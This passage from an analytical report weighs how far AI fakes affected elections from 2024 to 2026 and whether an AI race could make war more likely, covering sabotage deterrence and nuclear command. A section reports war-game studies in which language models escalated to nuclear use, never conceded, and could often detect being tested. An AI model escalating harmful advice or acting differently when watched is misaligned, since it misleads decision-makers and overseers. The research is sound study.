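|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, January | The main opposition party boycotted it, and mass protests brought down the government in August | Fake videos of minor candidates withdrawing |
| Pakistan, February | The government suspended mobile phone service on polling day, and several parties alleged rigging | Imran Khan, in prison, addressed supporters in a cloned voice |
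| Indonesia, February | The losing candidates challenged the result in court and failed | The winner, Prabowo Subianto, softened his image with cartoon avatars |
| India, April–June | Normal | Mostly trolling and campaign messages |
| Mexico, June | Killers murdered more than 30 candidates and would-be candidates, but the result stood | Scam adverts with a fake Claudia Sheinbaum |
| United Kingdom, July | Normal | A few viral fakes |
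| United States, November | Normal count and handover of power | A robocall in President Biden's voice |

Some of these elections did go badly, but AI had little to do with it. The Bangladeshi protests, for example, began over a quota for government jobs. The riots across England in the summer of 2024 best matched the Forum's fear of civil unrest caused by misinformation, though they had no connection with an election. A false rumour about the identity of a man who had killed three girls in Southport helped set them off, but the rumour was a made-up name in an ordinary post.

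The outcome hardly changed the experts' ranking. Misinformation stayed first on the Forum's two-year list in 2025 and was second in 2026.

### What researchers counted

After the elections, several groups counted AI fakes. They used different definitions, so their totals can't be compared directly.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Uses of AI in 2024 elections worldwide, from a list kept by *WIRED* magazine | 78, of which 39 were meant to deceive |
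| Alan Turing Institute | AI fakes that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections | 27, of which 16 were in Britain |
| News Literacy Project | False claims about the US election | About 6% of nearly 1,000 used generative AI |

Kapoor and Narayanan sorted their cases by intent. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, the apparent aim was to improve the campaign's own material. One Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages to voters and had a clone of his voice read them out. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and the other 35 were attempts to deceive people about politics. The list wrongly included a video that used a hired actor rather than AI. It also had gaps, as a similar list kept by the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, had 133 entries.

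The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, counted only items that had spread widely. It found almost no evidence that AI had affected the elections, according to VICE. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, was the only one of the three to compare AI with other methods. It found "cheap fakes", such as misleading edits, seven times as often as AI-made content. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common.

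### Why counting fakes reveals little about votes

A catalogue contains only the fakes that somebody noticed. A cloned voice in a private WhatsApp group may never reach a researcher, and text written by AI looks like any other text. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 catalogued falsehoods are known to involve AI, and that AI also wrote 30% of the other 940 without anyone detecting it. The true share would be 34% rather than 6%. This would not necessarily mean that AI had done more harm, because most people who believed those posts would probably have believed a human-written version too.

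Counts also weight every item equally, whether ten people believed it or a million. Kamala Harris would have won the presidency in 2024 if about 115,000 Trump voters in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin had switched to her. In principle, a single fake could have changed that many votes while 10,000 others changed none.

Polling evidence makes a large hidden AI effect in that election unlikely. Trump did slightly better than the polls predicted in the swing states, but he had also done so in 2016 and 2020, before convincing AI fakes were common. The results therefore show no unusual gap that would suggest an AI effect. A small effect would still be undetectable, since polls are often wrong by two or three points.

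### Slovakia, 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. The recording was harder to answer because it came out during a pre-election silence, when Slovak law restricts campaigning. At the time, Facebook's rules on manipulated media covered video but not audio.

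Final polls had put Progressive Slovakia roughly level with Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico. Smer won 23% to 18%, and many commentators concluded that a deepfake had swung the election.

The exit polls are a good reason to doubt this. Pollsters questioned voters after the recording had spread, so any effect it had should have shown up in the voters' answers. Yet both of the main exit polls underestimated Smer and put Progressive Slovakia ahead. The earlier polls had probably underestimated Smer in the same way, so there may have been no late swing.

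The margin of about 148,000 votes was also large for one recording to explain, since roughly 74,000 people, or one voter in 40, would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. Even with that lead, Fico's return depended on which smaller parties would join a coalition. The researchers Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in 2024 that low trust in institutions and politicians who repeated pro-Russian disinformation mattered more than the recording. The recording may have changed some votes, but the count went normally and Fico took office, so the election was not an institutional shock.

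### The New Hampshire robocall, 2024

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a clone of Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Estimates of the number of calls range from 5,000 to 25,000. Biden won by more than 50,000 votes as a write-in candidate, so he would have won even if every call had kept one of his supporters at home.

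Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's opponents, admitted arranging the calls and said he wanted to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of voter suppression in 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have made the same recording. They also doubt that many people would believe the president was phoning to ask them not to vote.

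### Romania, 2024

Of these cases, Romania's is the only one in which an election was halted. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in early polls, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. Its reasons included undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence".

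The intelligence files the government released mostly describe things other than AI, although a forecaster who predicted that AI would discredit a national election could cite that ruling as proof.

| Part of the campaign | What officials reported | Did it need generative AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated accounts | About 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active two weeks before the vote | No |
| Hidden funding | Georgescu declared no campaign spending, but one supporter's account paid TikTok users $381,000 in a month | No |
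| Promotion by TikTok | The platform did not label Georgescu's videos as political content, which helped them spread | No, though its recommendation system is an older kind of AI |
| AI-made content | The files contained little detail | Yes |

The accounts, the payments and TikTok's recommendations could all have worked in much the same way without generative AI. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, so AI-made content would have had to win him a great many votes to decide whether he reached the run-off. Generative AI probably contributed almost nothing to this shock. AI's contribution is larger if the term includes recommendation systems, but platforms had used those for years, and the warnings for 2024 were mostly about newer tools.

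Even the origin of the campaign is disputed. Romanian journalists reported that the tax authority had traced one group of paid influencers to the National Liberal Party. The party, which was then in government, said somebody had hijacked its advertising. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said the court had acted on "flimsy suspicions". Officials barred Georgescu from the repeat election in May 2025, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won.

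The court, not the online campaign, stopped the vote. Warnings about AI could make such rulings more likely by making judges quicker to assume that manipulation changed a result. It would be better to judge by how many votes the manipulation changed, but no court could gather that evidence in two weeks.

### The deepfakes of 2025

Two of the main fakes of 2025 were false reports that a candidate had withdrawn. On the eve of a local election in Buenos Aires in May, a fake video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that Silvia Lospennato, his party's leading candidate, had pulled out. She came third, and the 14-point gap between her and the winner was too large for the video to explain. In October, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly leaving the race, which she went on to win with 63% of the vote.

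Politicians and their campaigns published other fakes. Two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's party ran a Facebook page with AI-made images of Frans Timmermans, a rival party leader, before the Dutch election in October. Wilders apologised, and both parties lost seats. In New York, Andrew Cuomo's campaign posted and then deleted an AI video that portrayed supporters of Zohran Mamdani as criminals. Mamdani won by about nine points. In a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, three Republican-endorsed men released AI clips of their Democratic-backed opponents, all women, saying outrageous things. The men lost, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*.

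The people who try AI fakes may already be behind, so these losses don't prove that the fakes backfire. None of the fakes stopped an election or obviously affected who won. The false claims that a candidate had withdrawn were the most dangerous in principle, because a voter who believes one has no reason to wait for the candidate's reply.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, began reporting on AI-made adverts in May in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and updated its count in September in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by October the project had found 220 adverts that campaigns had made at least partly with AI.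 The last figure in the table comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

| Count in 2026 | AI-made adverts | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million |

The researchers found the adverts by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals in adverts they already tracked. They say the totals are too low because AI is hard to detect. However, the totals mostly reflect the cost of showing the adverts, not of making them with AI, and they include all the spending on an advert even if only one scene was made with AI. In May the total equalled only about 1% of spending on congressional and governors' races.

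Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) gives a figure of $50,000 for the 2024 cycle, which implies a more than 3,000-fold increase. That figure may be too low, because a group supporting Ron DeSantis reportedly spent about $1 million in July 2023 on an advert that used AI to imitate Trump's voice. Starting from $1 million, the increase would still be nearly 200-fold.

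Most of these adverts were attacks from known sponsors. One showed New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, walking with Mamdani and telling him "don't say affordable", a conversation that never happened. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that it carried no disclaimer. More than 70% of AI campaign videos lacked one, according to a report described in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) attributes this to a patchwork of state laws. Texas, for example, bans deceptive deepfakes of candidates only in the 30 days before an election.

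Foreign operators used AI too. A fake clip from a Cleveland television station claimed that former staff had accused Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, of sexual assault. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, linked the clip to a Russian operation, according to Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026). The same round-up includes a false story about Pennsylvania election workers destroying Trump ballots, which began on a Facebook page labelled as comedy and spread after people copied it without the label.

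By 26 October, NewsGuard had found that 32 false claims about the midterms had appeared 432 times across 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Not all of the claims were made with AI. Like the 2024 counts, this count does not measure how many people believed the claims.

### Did the adverts change votes?

Early in the campaign, strategists and experts said AI adverts "appear to be effective", according to The Express Tribune (2026). It cites as evidence a study in which people struggled to recognise deepfakes and the fakes affected their opinions. These findings don't show that AI adverts win more votes than ordinary ones.

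FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that the adverts mainly please the candidate's existing supporters. The adverts can attract followers and donations from around the country, but that does little for a candidate for city mayor. Some adverts flopped. In a Republican run-off for lieutenant governor of Alabama, Wes Allen's campaign used an AI raccoon that claimed to share a bed with his opponent, John Wahl. Viewers widely called it creepy, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns*.

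AI's effect is the difference between the votes won by adverts made with it and the votes campaigns would have won with ordinary adverts. Suppose that ordinary adverts win one vote for every $100, the estimate for video in the persuasion research. Spending $187 million on them would then win 1.87 million votes. If AI made the adverts 10% more persuasive, it would add 187,000 votes, spread over many races, but it would lose votes if it put viewers off.

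Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the adverts, according to Deck, so Democrats' use of AI did not offset Republicans', which makes it easier to look for an effect. Researchers could compare Republican candidates who relied heavily on AI adverts with similar candidates who spent as much on ordinary ones, adjusting for earlier polls. A party's overall result can't isolate the adverts' effect, because the economy and the president's popularity affect every race.

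As of early December, there is no known case of an AI fake stopping, annulling or reversing a midterm race.

### What voters learned from chatbots

Chatbots were a less visible influence. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarizes a meeting at Georgetown University where researchers compared evidence just before the midterms. In a Pew survey, only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. In two collections of chatbot conversations, 5% to 18% of queries were political. People asked for facts, such as the date of the election, far more often than they asked whom to vote for.

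In a survey by a foundation of political consultants, about 40% of voters said they had got election details from an AI summary in a search engine, Xinhua reports, but only 1% called AI their most credible source. Political groups on the left and right have begun advising candidates on how to influence what chatbots say about them.

Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that chatbots answered most questions about when, where and how to vote accurately about 92% to 95% of the time. If each of the roughly 21 million adults who used a chatbot asked one such question, between 1 million and 1.7 million got a wrong answer. Most of those errors would not stop anyone from voting, and they would affect supporters of both parties. But accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English, so errors could unintentionally affect Spanish-speaking voters more.

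### Three explanations for 2024

AI fakes were rarer in the 2024 elections than forecasters expected, and those that did appear caused less disruption than predicted. Weak AI tools, effective precautions and a mistaken theory of how misinformation works could each explain part of this.

VICE said AI tools were still too weak to produce propaganda that made much difference. That was only partly true even in 2024. The fake Biden and Šimečka recordings were good enough to cause alarm, and forgers had long been able to make convincing pictures without AI. By 2026 the explanation mostly no longer applied to images and video, since every tool the Brennan Center tested could produce convincing fakes. It may still apply to things AI could not do well in 2024, such as running thousands of believable accounts for months.

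Governments and companies took many precautions in 2024. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, many of them requiring labels, and a federal agency gave election officials an AI toolkit, according to the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. After the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled that robocalls with AI voices were illegal without the recipient's consent. That ruling and Kramer's fine may well have deterred imitators. Other precautions were easy to get around. OpenAI suspended chatbots that imitated the presidential candidates Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., but Kennedy's came back through another supplier, according to the Social Science Research Council.

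Campaigns also chose to limit their use of AI. A November 2025 study found that they were wary of generative AI because they feared a backlash from voters and the press, PolitiFact reports. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the site that the Trump administration's own AI images had made the practice seem more normal. Campaigns' restraint helps explain why AI was rare in 2024, but it can't fully explain the lack of disruption, because the restraint had faded by 2026 and no known disruption followed.

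The table sets out what each explanation implies about 2026.

| Explanation for 2024 | What should happen in 2026 | What did happen |
|---|---|---|
| The tools were weak | Better tools cause more disruption | Tools improved greatly, with no known disruption |
| Precautions worked | Disruption appears where precautions weaken | Some precautions weakened and others grew, with no known disruption |
| The theory was wrong | Use of AI can grow without disruption | Use grew enormously, with no known disruption |

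The effect of the precautions is the hardest to judge. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners before the midterms. If that cooperation had been protecting elections, weakening it should have made this visible. But other precautions were in place. FiftyPlusOne counts at least 29 states that now restrict AI adverts, and AI companies set up election "war rooms" (Newton, 2026, *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*). OpenAI also caught the Iranian operation that used invented journalists.

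The midterms therefore give only moderate support to the third explanation, Kapoor and Narayanan's view that demand for false stories matters more than supply. An observer might start with equal confidence in all three explanations, and put the chance of an election without an AI shock at 50% if weak tools explain the lack of a shock in 2024, 70% if precautions do, and 95% if Kapoor and Narayanan are right. After the midterms, that observer should put 44% on Kapoor and Narayanan's view, 33% on precautions and 23% on weak tools. Anyone who thinks shocks are rare even with strong tools and poor precautions should change their mind less.

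Midterms are also an easier test than a presidential election. They consist of hundreds of separate races, so a fake in one state rarely affects the others, and there is no single national winner for half the country to reject. The midterms also didn't test whether chatbots can persuade voters on a large scale, because few people asked one for advice.

Fakes could also have caused harm that election results would not show. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) cites experts who said that voters might begin to doubt real footage.

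### Forecasts for 2028

Forecasts for the 2028 US presidential election resemble the warnings of 2024. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that some people expected swarms of AI-controlled accounts to be operating at scale by then. Bode and Groome report that Lia Merivaki, a political scientist who studies election officials, called AI's threat to election administration systemic and urged states to regulate AI themselves because there is no federal law. Linzer said election officials and AI companies communicate too little. Bode and Groome conclude that both problems need attention before 2028.

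New rules could change the conditions before then. The Washington Examiner reported that Democrats planned to restrict or ban AI in political adverts if they won big in November. Such a law would affect American campaigns much more than foreign operators, who already hide what they do.

None of these forecasts can be scored as written. A better question is whether, by the end of 2028, a court will annul a presidential election somewhere in the world mainly because of AI-made content or AI-run accounts. The rate of annulments since 2004 implies about a 50% chance that a court will annul a presidential election for any reason in the two years to the end of 2028. If one in ten such rulings rested mainly on AI, the chance of an AI-based annulment would be about 5%. One in ten seems reasonable because the only ruling so far to mention AI was mostly about paid promotion and coordinated accounts.

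If the rule counted any judgment that lists AI among its reasons, as Romania's did, the share might be three in ten and the chance 15%. But this looser rule would reward forecasters for predicting how judges word their rulings. It would also miss the outcome that worries American officials most, a losing candidate's supporters rejecting an accurate count, which would need its own question. The first large test for a national result is France's presidential election in April 2027.

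## Could AI make war between states more likely within a few years?

Governments almost always start wars on purpose, so AI mainly raises the risk by changing what leaders fear, what they believe or how long they have to decide. A government might attack a rival's AI programme to avoid falling behind. AI advice and automated weapons might rush it into a decision, and fakes might mislead it about what the other side has done. AI might also make a government doubt that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack.

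### Attacking a rival before it pulls ahead

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some peaceful deal. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was that a country growing stronger can't bind itself to keep its promises later.

Suppose two invented countries, Rowan and Osier, dispute a territory worth 100 units, of which 20 come over the next two years and 80 after that. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war today. The winner would take everything, and each side would lose 15 units in the fighting, so war is worth 35 to each (50% × 100 − 15). An equal split is worth 50 to each, so both prefer it.

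Rowan then learns that Osier will finish a powerful AI system in two years, which will cut Rowan's chance of winning to 10%. Rowan would then expect to lose more than it gained by fighting (10% × 80 − 15 = −7), so Osier could take the whole territory unopposed. Even if Osier gives up its entire share for the first two years, peace is worth only 20 to Rowan, compared with 35 for attacking now. Osier would gladly promise Rowan another 20 later, making peace worth 40 to Rowan and 60 to Osier, but Rowan has no reason to expect Osier to keep that promise.

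Real leaders would be unsure whether AI would shift power that far. If Rowan thinks the chance of such a shift is q, and expects to keep its half if the shift doesn't happen, peace is worth 10 + 40(1 − q) to Rowan. Attacking looks better once q exceeds 37.5%. If Osier gives up its current share, that threshold rises to 62.5%.

Nuclear weapons can remove Rowan's reason to go to war. If the risk of retaliation raises the expected damage from war from 15 to 50, war is worth nothing to Rowan. It does better to keep its share for two more years, even if it is certain to lose the rest.

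Sabotage is harder to deter because the attacker has less to lose. If q is 30%, Rowan expects to lose 12 units to Osier's AI (30% × 40). A cyberattack with a one-in-four chance of stopping the project is worth 3 units to Rowan, so Rowan gains if it expects to lose less than 3 units from the attack, including any retaliation.

### Would leaders act on this argument?

The argument that AI could make war more likely depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines when a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, could tempt states into war. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the paper as finding that it could do so if people believe in powerful AI. This is a problem for anyone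 who warns governments about AI, because a leader who takes the warning seriously has more reason to attack.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war will happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

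China may not want to stop American AI progress, let alone bomb the companies behind it, because it could benefit from their work. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, suggests in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that Chinese leaders might prefer to let American companies take the lead, steal or copy their work, and then use it more effectively.

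History suggests that states attack dangerous programmes but choose their targets carefully. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives examples of covert sabotage, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American ones on North Korea's. Those cyberattacks did not start a war. Judging by this record, covert sabotage of an AI project is much more likely than an air strike on one in the United States or China.

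Data centres can also become targets in a war that started for other reasons. In March 2026, Amazon said drones had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the war with Iran. The attacks show that large data centres are hard to protect, but they are not evidence that any state will go to war to stop AI progress.

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. AI would be a background cause of such a war, since China's claim to the island is much older than the chip industry.

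### The deterrence proposal in "Superintelligence Strategy"

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the temptation to attack as a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could still destroy the other in return.

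The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A state that controlled superintelligence alone could dominate its rivals.
2. Rivals know this and watch each other's most advanced projects.
3. If one state makes a bid for dominance, the others sabotage its project. They start with covert interference and cyberattacks, and move on to physical attacks on data centres if those fail.
4. Each state expects sabotage, so none makes the bid.

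To keep this arrangement stable, they want governments to agree in advance which projects are threatening, improve their ability to check, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game, and offers some support for the idea that sabotage is tempting. If the two countries choose only once, both do best to sabotage. Adding shared dangers to the model, such as losing control of AI, can make cooperation worthwhile.

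Critics' most basic objection is that AI development has no clear red line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. A government might regard a new training run as routine while its rival sees it as the start of a bid for dominance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* that states could not reliably monitor such a line, and doubts that sabotage would stop a determined project.

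AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains that AI progress is hard to observe because spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but can't see a better algorithm from above. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Spying could also help a state catch up, so its rival might treat monitoring as theft.

False alarms are a serious problem when the real event is rare. Suppose that in any given year there is a 2% chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would detect 80% of breakthroughs, but would raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. They would raise an alarm in 6.5% of years, and about three-quarters of those alarms would be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a project that posed no immediate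 threat.

Better defences for AI projects could increase the risk of war. If projects could resist hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, a situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a superpower would be tempted to sabotage a threatening AI project even if nobody endorsed the idea, so governments should build a deterrence policy around that temptation. This is a fair reply to people who assume that rejecting MAIM would prevent sabotage. But it does not solve the problem of false alarms, and announcing a policy of sabotage could make officials more willing to carry it out.

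Other proposals are meant to reduce the fear itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to crush its adversaries, the promise Osier could not make. It concludes that this would be hard if rivals were sure the United States would gain and abuse a decisive advantage, but partial reassurance might be enough while they remain uncertain. In the example, reassurance would be enough if it kept Rowan's estimate below 37.5%. RAND researchers propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy of making AI infrastructure more resilient, so that attacking it achieves less. Both approaches look more useful over the next few years than MAIM, because neither requires governments to identify a breakthrough correctly before they act.

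### Language models in simulated crises

AI could also make a crisis more dangerous by giving leaders aggressive advice. Researchers have tested this by letting language models run imaginary countries.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. In each run, eight copies of one model each led a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from actions that ranged from talks to nuclear strikes. Five models, all now obsolete, each played ten runs in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 runs. Every model escalated to some extent, even when the scenario began peacefully. Nuclear strikes were rare, and most came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

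Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported a more detailed test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. To represent accidents, the simulator occasionally replaced one side's choice with a more aggressive one and informed only that side.

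Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of a game against itself.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of all-out nuclear attack | Deliberately chose all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 also ended up in all-out nuclear war twice, when accidents made already extreme moves more severe. Both sides made nuclear threats or raised alerts in 95% of games, but this is not the rate of nuclear use.

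No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions or surrender. Threats usually failed. The opponent backed down only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action and 18% of the time after actual nuclear use.

The most useful result is that GPT-5.2 escalated to nuclear use more often when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached tactical nuclear use on one of the six sides it played and lost every game against another model. When there was a deadline, it reached nuclear use on all eight sides and won 75% of its games. A government that tested the model only in open-ended crises would have badly misjudged how it acts under a deadline. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the gap.

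### Comparisons with human players

Payne's experiment had no human players, but in 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The two groups made many of the same choices, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted more strongly to changes in the scenario. The models also took little account of the players' personalities, so a team of strict pacifists behaved much like any other.

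Older war games suggest that people are more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than Payne's models were. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of American games from the Cold War and found that players, who included senior officials, usually avoided using nuclear weapons even when the rules allowed it. Those players also faced no real consequences, so the lack of stakes can't by itself explain the models' behaviour. But their games had different rules from Payne's, so the gap between people and models could be smaller than it looks.

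Payne's rules may have encouraged escalation. He designed one leader to be risk-tolerant, several scenarios threatened the player with ruin, and every game produced a winner. A model that treats the game as a contest may escalate to win it. Rendall and colleagues note that the newest models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes it harder still to infer what they would do in a real crisis.

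A game with no real stakes can therefore reveal weaknesses, such as a tendency to escalate near a deadline, but not how often a government would use nuclear weapons on a model's advice. That would require officials to ask a model, receive an aggressive answer and follow it. If a model recommended nuclear use in 76% of severe crises, the share of all sides that reached nuclear use in Payne's games, and a president followed that advice once in 1,000 times, the added risk would be less than 0.1% per crisis. The greater danger is probably that dozens of staff will use similar models to summarise intelligence, and the summaries will all make the other side look slightly more hostile than it is.

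### Nuclear forces and their command systems

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then several more, and rated the warning's reliability as "high". Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system had faults because the military had rushed it into service, so he reported the alert as a false alarm (World Economic Forum, 2018). A better-trained warning system might not have raised the false alarm, but if the response had been automated, nobody could have corrected the error.

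In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues are not sure that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as "dead hand", to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed, and a weaker state that feared losing its weapons might want something similar. Even with people in charge, an officer with five minutes to decide may accept what the computer recommends.

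AI could also make nuclear war more likely if leaders believed it could find and destroy all of an enemy's weapons. Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that such an attack is very unlikely to work. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment, without having practised on the real target. If the enemy has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 100 is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising the figure to 99.9% still leaves about a 10% chance that at least one survives, and one may be enough to destroy a city. The defender can also add decoys, keep command systems off the internet and hide more weapons.

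These calculations might not fully reassure a frightened government. Fearon himself expects states to build more weapons if AI seems to threaten the ones they have, and such an arms race has its own dangers. RAND warned in 2018 that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040, mainly by encouraging people to take terrible risks, according to ScienceBlog's *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*. The warning didn't include a probability. Over the next five years, a false belief that AI has made a surprise attack possible seems a greater danger than AI actually making one possible.

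### False media in two wars

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025. India launched missiles on 7 May in response to a massacre of 26 people in Kashmir the previous month. During the fighting, a deepfake appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Hundreds of thousands of people saw it, and several Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Much of the other false material was old footage or clips from video games. Some of the most alarming false stories did not depend on fake images, such as Indian television reports that the navy had attacked Karachi's port.

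The fighting stopped on 10 May, after senior officers from the two armies spoke by telephone. Each government had its own radar and pilots' reports, so neither depended on social media to know whether it had lost an aircraft. Fakes could still have made compromise harder by convincing voters that their side was winning, but nobody has shown that they did. A US congressional commission later reported that China had used fake accounts to spread AI-made images of wrecked French-built Indian jets in order to promote sales of Chinese aircraft.

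The war with Iran, which began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, produced many more fakes. *The New York Times* identified more than 110 AI-made images and videos about it in about two weeks, many of them showing imaginary damage to Israeli cities or American forces. Real footage also came under suspicion. When rumours spread that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, was dead and that his recent appearances were AI-made, he posted a video from a café to disprove them. In a nuclear crisis, a leader might have to overcome similar doubts about a more important message.

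Military AI had a clearer effect on the war than AI-made media did. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said in March that AI tools were doing in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that people made the final decisions about what to hit. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Once a war starts, that speed can make it more destructive and leave less time for diplomacy. It can also spread old mistakes faster. Reporters said a preliminary American inquiry blamed outdated targeting data for a strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed more than 100 people. There is no public proof that AI caused that error.

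AI did not rush the United States into the war, which followed weeks of negotiations and a visible military build-up. There is no public evidence that a fake changed a decision to attack or retaliate in either conflict. This is only moderately reassuring, because governments may not reveal for decades what intelligence their leaders saw. Fakes would be most dangerous between states with poor intelligence and no working hotline, and the United States and Israel have neither problem.

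### Forecasts of war and nuclear use

Few published forecasts of war separate the effect of AI from other causes.

| Forecast | Result | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2024: nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | Median expert 5%, median superforecaster 1% | Any cause counts |
| Atlantic Council, survey of 357 strategists published in 2025: somebody uses a nuclear weapon within ten years | 48% of respondents expected it | Any cause counts |
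| Same survey: China tries to take Taiwan by force within ten years | 65% of respondents expected it | Any cause counts |

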